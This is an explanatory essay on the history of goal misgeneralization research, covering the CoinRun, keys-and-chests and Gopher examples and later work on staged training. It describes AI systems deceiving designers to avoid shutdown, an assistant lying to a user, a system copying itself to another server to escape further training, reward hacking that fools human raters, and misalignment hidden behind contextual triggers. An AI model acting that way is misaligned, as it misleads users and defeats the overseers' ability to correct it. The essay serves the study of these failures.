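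The keys-and-chests experiment is the hardest to assign a date to. Its technical requirements were similar to those of the other mazes, although the agent had to learn to collect a key before it could open a chest. Barnett published his design in September 2019, and Procgen's Heist, which the team adapted, came out three months later. In practice, the end of 2019 is a fair earliest date for this experiment.

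Procgen made the whole set of experiments much easier because a small team could use one package to adapt several games and train the same kind of agent on each. The team used Lee's code, so it did not have to write its own training program in PyTorch, a machine learning library.

Most of the follow-up work did not have to wait until 2022 either. A researcher could have made the end wall permeable by editing the game, and could have compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin just by reading one of the network's outputs. Langosco and colleagues mapped influential pixels with a method from 2013, and the agents-and-devices test was public by the end of May 2018. Only the search for coin-detecting features clearly depended on later work, since the 2021 team used tools that Hilton and colleagues had published in 2020.

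## Why the experiments were not run sooner, and what they would have shown

Since suitable games, algorithms and processors were available, the delay must have had other causes. The 2021 team doesn't seem to have published an explanation. When Koch and Langosco presented the results, they wrote only that nobody had yet demonstrated the failure empirically. Any explanation must therefore rely on dates and on what researchers wrote at the time, and much of it is inference.

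Researchers could probably have run the maze experiment from February 2018, 19 months before Hubinger and Shah published their proposals in September 2019. The preprint came out 20 months after the proposals. CoinRun was released in December 2018, only nine months before the proposals. The delays before and after September 2019 may need different explanations, because nobody had described the experiment in detail until then, and afterwards nobody ran it for a long time.

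### A failure without a name

Langosco and colleagues write that Hubinger's team (June 2019) and Mikulik (August 2019) were "perhaps the first" to distinguish explicitly between losing a skill and pursuing a wrong goal. Before that, a researcher whose agent did badly on changed levels would have called it poor generalization. A CoinRun agent pressed against the end wall fits that description, so the researcher would have had no particular reason to ask where it was heading.

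This is probably a large part of the explanation for 2018, but people had been close to the idea for years. Yudkowsky had argued in 2016 that evolution produced brains whose goals later diverged from reproduction. In mainstream reinforcement learning, Singh and colleagues had drawn the same comparison in 2010. As Langosco and colleagues summarize their point, an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy instead. Singh's team was describing an advantage of proxies, but it is easy to infer the danger that an agent will keep pursuing a proxy after it has stopped being useful. Apparently nobody tested for that danger in an experiment.

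The benchmarks made an accidental discovery unlikely, because researchers who used CoinRun as intended always tested their agents with the coin at the end of the level. Even a researcher who saw the failure might not have recognised it. The clearest unplanned case is the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres, and Shah and colleagues thank Ed Hughes for alerting them to it. By then the failure had a name, and they were collecting examples of it. In 2018, researchers might have reported similar behaviour as a low test score.

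The benchmarks are a much weaker explanation for the delay after September 2019. Anyone who had read the proposals knew that the test had to separate the goal from the proxy, and moving the coin took only a small edit.

### What safety researchers tested instead

Early AI safety researchers may also have preferred theory to experiments. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) wrote in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that most technical safety research up to then had aimed at a theoretical understanding of unsafe behaviour. They also saw a recent shift towards experiments, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016).

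Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) make a similar criticism of the literature on AI risk in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They write that most earlier arguments relied on abstract concepts, especially from classical AI, without connecting them to modern machine learning, and that those about deep learning were very informal. But they accept informal reasoning. They think researchers have to reason about some dangers before anyone has observed them cleanly, because new behaviours can appear in neural networks with little warning.

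The criticism fits the discussion of inner alignment well, since that discussion took place mostly in essays and forum posts until 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger described his research at OpenAI, and later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as theoretical. The list of proposed experiments also came from his time at OpenAI.

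By 2018 safety researchers had run a fair number of experiments, but mainly on rewards that failed to express what the designers wanted. The boat that circled in the lagoon was one example. Another came from 2017 research on learning rewards from people's judgments. As Ngo and colleagues retell it, a simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. It appeared to be grasping the ball, so the people judging it rewarded it.

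DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds had much the same emphasis. Each of the nine environments had a reward function, which the agent tried to maximize, and a hidden performance function, which measured what the designers wanted. In one environment, a pink tile in a corridor stopped the agent half the time. A purple button would switch the tile off, but the agent had to take a longer route to reach it. The designers wanted the agent to risk the interruption. An agent trained with A2C learned to press the button, while one trained with Rainbow DQN went straight down the corridor. Nothing in the reward discouraged pressing the button, so the A2C agent's behaviour was a case of reward misspecification.

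Shah and colleagues, following Ortega and colleagues, separate three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they write down, and the one that best describes what the system does. In the gridworlds, the performance function represents the first and the reward function the second. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the written objective and the system's behaviour, and researchers could not use either function to identify what goal an agent was pursuing instead.

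One gridworld did combine a correct reward with a test that differed from training. The agent had to reach a green square without stepping on lava, which gave a negative reward and ended the episode. For the test, Leike and colleagues shifted the lava so that it blocked the old route, and the agents moved straight into it. The agents had trained on one layout, so they had probably memorized a path. The green square also stayed near the top right, so the test could not show whether an agent had learned to reach the square or that part of the grid. To get the 2021 maze result, the researchers would have had to vary the layout in training and then move the green square in the test.

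People at DeepMind had several other parts of the later work by the end of 2018. Orseau, who helped create the gridworlds, published the agents-and-devices test in May, and Leike and David Krueger described the reward-result gap in November. Orseau and Krueger later co-wrote the paper by Langosco and colleagues, and Krakovna worked with Shah on the 2022 study. These researchers had suitable environments and knew how to run experiments, so a general preference for theory can't have stopped them. It seems more likely that they were focused on bad rewards.

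It was reasonable to focus on bad rewards first. Shah and colleagues advise designers to make sure the reward is good before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization. Bad rewards were also easier to notice, because agents were already exploiting them in ordinary training.

### Twenty months with a proposal

The best-documented explanation for the delay after September 2019 is that the people who had described the experiment were busy with other things. Shah had no plans to work on his proposal soon, and Hubinger continued his theoretical research.

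The experiments got done when new people, the AI Safety Camp team, took them on. The team had a preprint by May 2021, so the project probably took no more than about five months. Hubinger and Shah advised the team throughout. They evidently had time to advise such a project but not to carry it out.

Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle, at least by 2021. The Alignment Newsletter issue that covered the result also had a notice about the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Sharkey. Shah had heard that the fund was limited by the number of good applications.

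However, a shortage of people, which could have delayed almost any experiment, doesn't explain why everybody gave this one low priority when it needed fairly few resources and Hubinger called it the one he most wanted someone to do. Researchers' expectations of the experiment probably mattered too.

#### Expecting it to be harder

Shah doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments, and Hubinger thought the network had to search internally. A reader who took both seriously might have planned a much larger project than moving a coin, with a rich physics simulation, a special network, and some way of checking that the network searched.

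The 2021 agents used an ordinary network, and nobody has shown that they learned to search, so search was probably unnecessary for the failure Hubinger wanted to demonstrate. Shah correctly predicted that an agent would keep its skills if the test only moved the target. He also predicted failure in larger mazes, but the team did not report a test with those.

Hubinger also expected researchers to see side-effect proxies first, where pursuing the proxy happens to produce the reward. That has held up so far. None of the four demonstrations is an example of his harder case, where the agent pursues the reward only as a means to something else. Langosco and colleagues label the keys "instrumental goals", but in Hubinger's terms they are also a side-effect proxy, because collecting keys leads to opening chests.

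The team avoided the problem of search by asking about behaviour instead. In a companion post, Koch and Langosco described two approaches to inner alignment. Researchers can ask whether a network contains an optimization algorithm with an explicit objective, or ask only how the system behaves outside its training situations. In the newsletter, Shah strongly preferred the behavioural approach, but warned that his support was not independent evidence, since Koch and Langosco's account drew partly on his talks, comments and conversations with them.

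The beliefs are well documented, but their effect on the delay is an inference. There is no record of anyone dropping the experiment because existing networks seemed too weak. Despite his other doubts, Shah thought current systems might well get Barnett's keys and chests example wrong.

#### Expecting it to be obvious

Hubinger had worried that a demonstration with two identical rewards would be trivial, and Shah agreed that such a setup was not particularly interesting or surprising. Koch and Langosco acknowledged in 2021 that the problem might already seem obvious to many alignment researchers. Demonstrating a result that one's colleagues take for granted is unattractive work, especially for someone who could be developing new theory.

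It was obvious that the failure could happen, but few people would have predicted that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels would correct most of it, or that the critic would assign high value to the wall while the actor ran through it. Someone who skipped the experiment because the outcome seemed certain would have missed these findings.

An experiment might also have given no clear result. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, members of Shah's team recalled how much they had to adjust their own examples. In the game with monsters, the agent at first learned to run away instead of picking up shields, so they made the monsters faster. Another time it wandered about without planning a path. The team also meant to include shields and monsters in the game with trees, but removed them after trying for quite a while without finding an algorithm that could learn the game.

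They also tried many things that never worked well enough to publish. For instance, they guessed that a language model trained to summarize news might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it seemed to be behaving strangely in general rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

Other researchers may therefore have attempted a demonstration before 2021 and given up without saying so, though there is no evidence that they did. The choice of CoinRun also looks important, because agents trained on the game already had skills that worked on new levels, and the game had a proxy that was easy to remove.

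### How people received the result

Shah made the 2021 work the first highlight in his newsletter and wrote that he was glad "these experiments have finally been run". He especially liked CoinRun because the agent so clearly kept its skills but lost its goal. Another reader praised the videos but suggested short clips, since the clip of the boat in the lagoon had spread partly because it was funny and easy to share.

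In 2021, ICML also listed a presentation of the preprint by Langosco and Sharkey under its first title, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. ICML published the revised paper, which Krueger helped to write, a year later. Krueger later discussed communicating alignment to machine learning researchers in an interview, *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*.

Readers soon asked whether anyone could have predicted which goal the agent would learn. After talks by Krueger and Shah at the Human-aligned AI Summer School, two participants discussed this in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, using CoinRun as their example. The question was more useful than whether the failure exists, and it became a separate research topic.

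The result also gave people who write about AI risk a concrete example to cite. Ngo and colleagues use keys and chests to introduce goal misgeneralization in their paper at ICLR, another major machine learning conference. Nobody seems to have measured whether such examples changed the minds of sceptical researchers. Publication at these conferences shows that reviewers found the work sound and interesting enough, which is easier to achieve than changing a sceptic's mind.

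### What an earlier result would have been worth

If someone had taken up the proposals in September 2019 and worked as quickly as the 2021 team, the result would have come out around February 2020, about 15 months earlier than it did. To get a result by early 2019, someone would have had to invent the experiment as well as run it.

Koch and Langosco mainly wanted to convince the wider machine learning community, especially researchers who study how systems perform in unfamiliar situations. That audience was already interested in closely related problems in early 2020, when Procgen had just come out and Geirhos and colleagues were writing about shortcuts. Hilton's team studied a CoinRun agent later that year and might well have moved the coin if they had known about the failure.

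Research on generalization might also have measured different things. Ngo and colleagues explain why with an agent made of two learned parts. One part predicts what happens next,

p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

and the other predicts the reward in each state,

p(rₜ | sₜ)

The agent considers possible plans, predicts where each one leads, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Better predictions of what happens next should make the agent more competent in new situations. But if its reward predictions are systematically wrong, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong outcome.

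An improvement in skill might raise the test score in most unfamiliar levels while making the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal in the rest. Researchers who track only the score could miss the second effect. The CoinRun agent isn't divided into separate parts for skill and goal, so this is an argument about why the distinction matters, not a description of what happened in 2021.

#### A head start on prevention

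It is harder to assess whether an earlier demonstration would have helped prevent goal misgeneralization. The original experiment included the simplest remedy, more varied training, and reinforcement learning researchers were already using varied levels for other reasons. The more specialized methods appeared in 2023 and 2025. An earlier demonstration might have brought them forward, but probably not by the full 15 months, since they also depended on other ideas.

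The demonstration gave later researchers a shared test case. Armstrong (2023), for example, tested a remedy on CoinRun, and others can compare their own methods with that remedy on the same game. But CoinRun is a simple example, and a method that handles one coin and one wall may fail when designers can't list the possible goals.

Starting sooner would have helped most in finding out how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues say their examples show little about this because they designed many of them to produce it. They want researchers to vary, in tests, features that never change in training, and count how many cause goal misgeneralization. They also want to know how that number changes with system size. Much of this work could have started with small agents, on a modest budget, right after the first demonstration.

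#### What it could not have shown

The worst outcome Shah and colleagues discuss is deception. They imagine two very capable systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intended, while the other has a different goal but waits to pursue it because its designers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Even a correct reward would be the same for both, just as the reward in CoinRun was the same whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall.

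The CoinRun agent behaves well in training because its proxy happens to lead to the coin, not because it is hiding anything. It has no information about its designers, and the game gives it nothing to be deceptive about. An experiment in 2019 would have been as uninformative about deception as the one in 2021.

Some of the proposed remedies have the same limit. Shah and colleagues suggest looking inside a network for signs that it "knows" its behaviour is not what people intended, or having other models point out flaws in its behaviour. In one version, called debate, two models earn rewards for exposing each other's mistakes. These methods are meant for a system that behaves in ways it knows people did not intend, and the CoinRun agent has no such knowledge to find.

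The result also would not have settled the argument about learned search. Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans towards internal goals if it represents possible outcomes and which actions lead to them, and consistently uses both representations to bring about the outcomes it favours. They cite Guez and colleagues' Sokoban agents as evidence that planning can emerge in simple domains. CoinRun provides evidence against planning, since the agent's actor mostly just moved right.

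Even so, the lack of evidence about deception was not a good reason to wait. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter summarized a dialogue by John Schulman in which a sceptic asks why researchers shouldn't postpone alignment work until superhuman systems exist. An advocate replies that alignment may need many conceptual advances, and that current models' abilities don't limit many of the approaches. Distinguishing an agent's skill from its goals was one such advance, and researchers needed only a platform game to demonstrate it.

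### From game-playing agents to language models

Shah and colleagues gave the first examples in language models in 2022. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the value of each unknown. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher learned the task from the prompt, without any change to its weights.

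Two rules fit these examples. The intended rule is to ask about every unknown and then answer. The alternative adds a requirement to ask at least one question. Both rules produce the same behaviour whenever an expression has an unknown, so Gopher's correct behaviour with one or three unknowns does not show which one it learned. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer.

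The structure is the same as in CoinRun, with asking questions in place of reaching the end wall. A designer can't tell a CoinRun agent about the coin, but Gopher's prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it had the values of all the variables, and Gopher still failed. The failure was harmless, and Gopher is far behind current models, so the example only establishes that goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning.

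Their second example was more serious but less clear. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a model with 175 billion weights, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculated that the model had been trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always right, and had learned to be informative regardless of harm.

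However, OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the advice to a polite refusal, the reward was wrong and the model had learned it correctly. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes settling whether the reward was wrong by what the raters would have done if the model had declined, but that is hard to find out afterwards.

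This uncertainty is a good reason to study small agents. In CoinRun, researchers can be certain that the reward was correct. With a language model, they may have to reconstruct what thousands of ratings rewarded, and the post predicts that this will get harder as systems become more complicated.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model may have far more information about its designers' intentions than it uses. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it knows she prefers video calls, but it keeps booking restaurants and lies to her about the risk of infection. The CoinRun agent could not fail in this way, because it never had any evidence that people wanted the coin rather than the wall.

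That extra knowledge might make alignment easier or harder. The sceptic in Schulman's dialogue expects alignment to get easier, since smarter models learn the difference between, say, human smiles and human well-being. The advocate partly agrees but says smarter models also find more unexpected ways to exploit their rewards. Experiments with agents that know nothing about people can't settle this.

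Deployed systems might also keep learning, and could then correct a wrong goal after making a mistake. This works if the mistake is small and the system receives a useful signal about it. The tree-chopping agent eventually recovered, but only because new trees could still grow. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* adds that a more capable system might end the learning process, for example by copying itself to another server.

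#### Training in several stages

Researchers may still learn more from small agents about how training forms goals. Companies now train their most advanced models in stages. According to Brown and Young, a model first learns to predict text, then imitates examples, and then undergoes reinforcement learning from human feedback and on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some stages are meant to shape the model's values. If goals from one stage survive the next, the order and content of the stages could matter a great deal.

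Brown and Young found that early goals do survive in their maze agents. Their model also estimates how far training on one object changes an agent's attitude to another. In a simplified form, after training on object A,

change in value of B = (target value − current value of A) × similarity of A and B / similarity of A to itself

The similarities come from fitting the model to the agents' behaviour. Suppose that the target value is 2, the agent already values A at 0.5, and B has a similarity of 0.4 to A, on a scale where A's similarity to itself is 1. Training on A then raises the value of B by (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, although the agent never trained on B. If the agent had already valued A at 2, further training on A would have changed nothing.

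Researchers have seen further training spread to unrelated behaviour in language models too. Brown and Young cite *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, which reports that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a language model broadly misaligned. The narrow task may strengthen some general feature that many other behaviours share, which would fit the formula. But for now this is only an analogy, because nobody has a list of the relevant features in a language model, let alone their similarities.

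These results are also not necessarily cases of goal misgeneralization. The term applies only when training rewarded what the designers wanted but still produced a wrong goal. If the narrow task itself taught bad behaviour, the surprise is how far it spread.

Brown and Young also cite *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) by Dubiński and colleagues, which reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers. This is closer to the CoinRun result, because a test without the trigger would miss the misalignment, just as the agent looked perfectly aligned whenever the coin was at the end of the level.

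Brown and Young chose a toy setting so that they could vary the training systematically, and they describe the work as a foundation for studying larger systems. They do not claim that their formula applies to language models. Gopher had about 58,000 times as many weights as their agents, which went through at most two stages of training. The formula adds up the values of separate features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complex goals.

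The obvious next test is to train a modest language model on two goals, one after the other, and check whether its full training history predicts its behaviour in new situations better than the last stage alone. If the history helped as much as it did with the maze agents, researchers would have much better grounds for using small agents to study large models.
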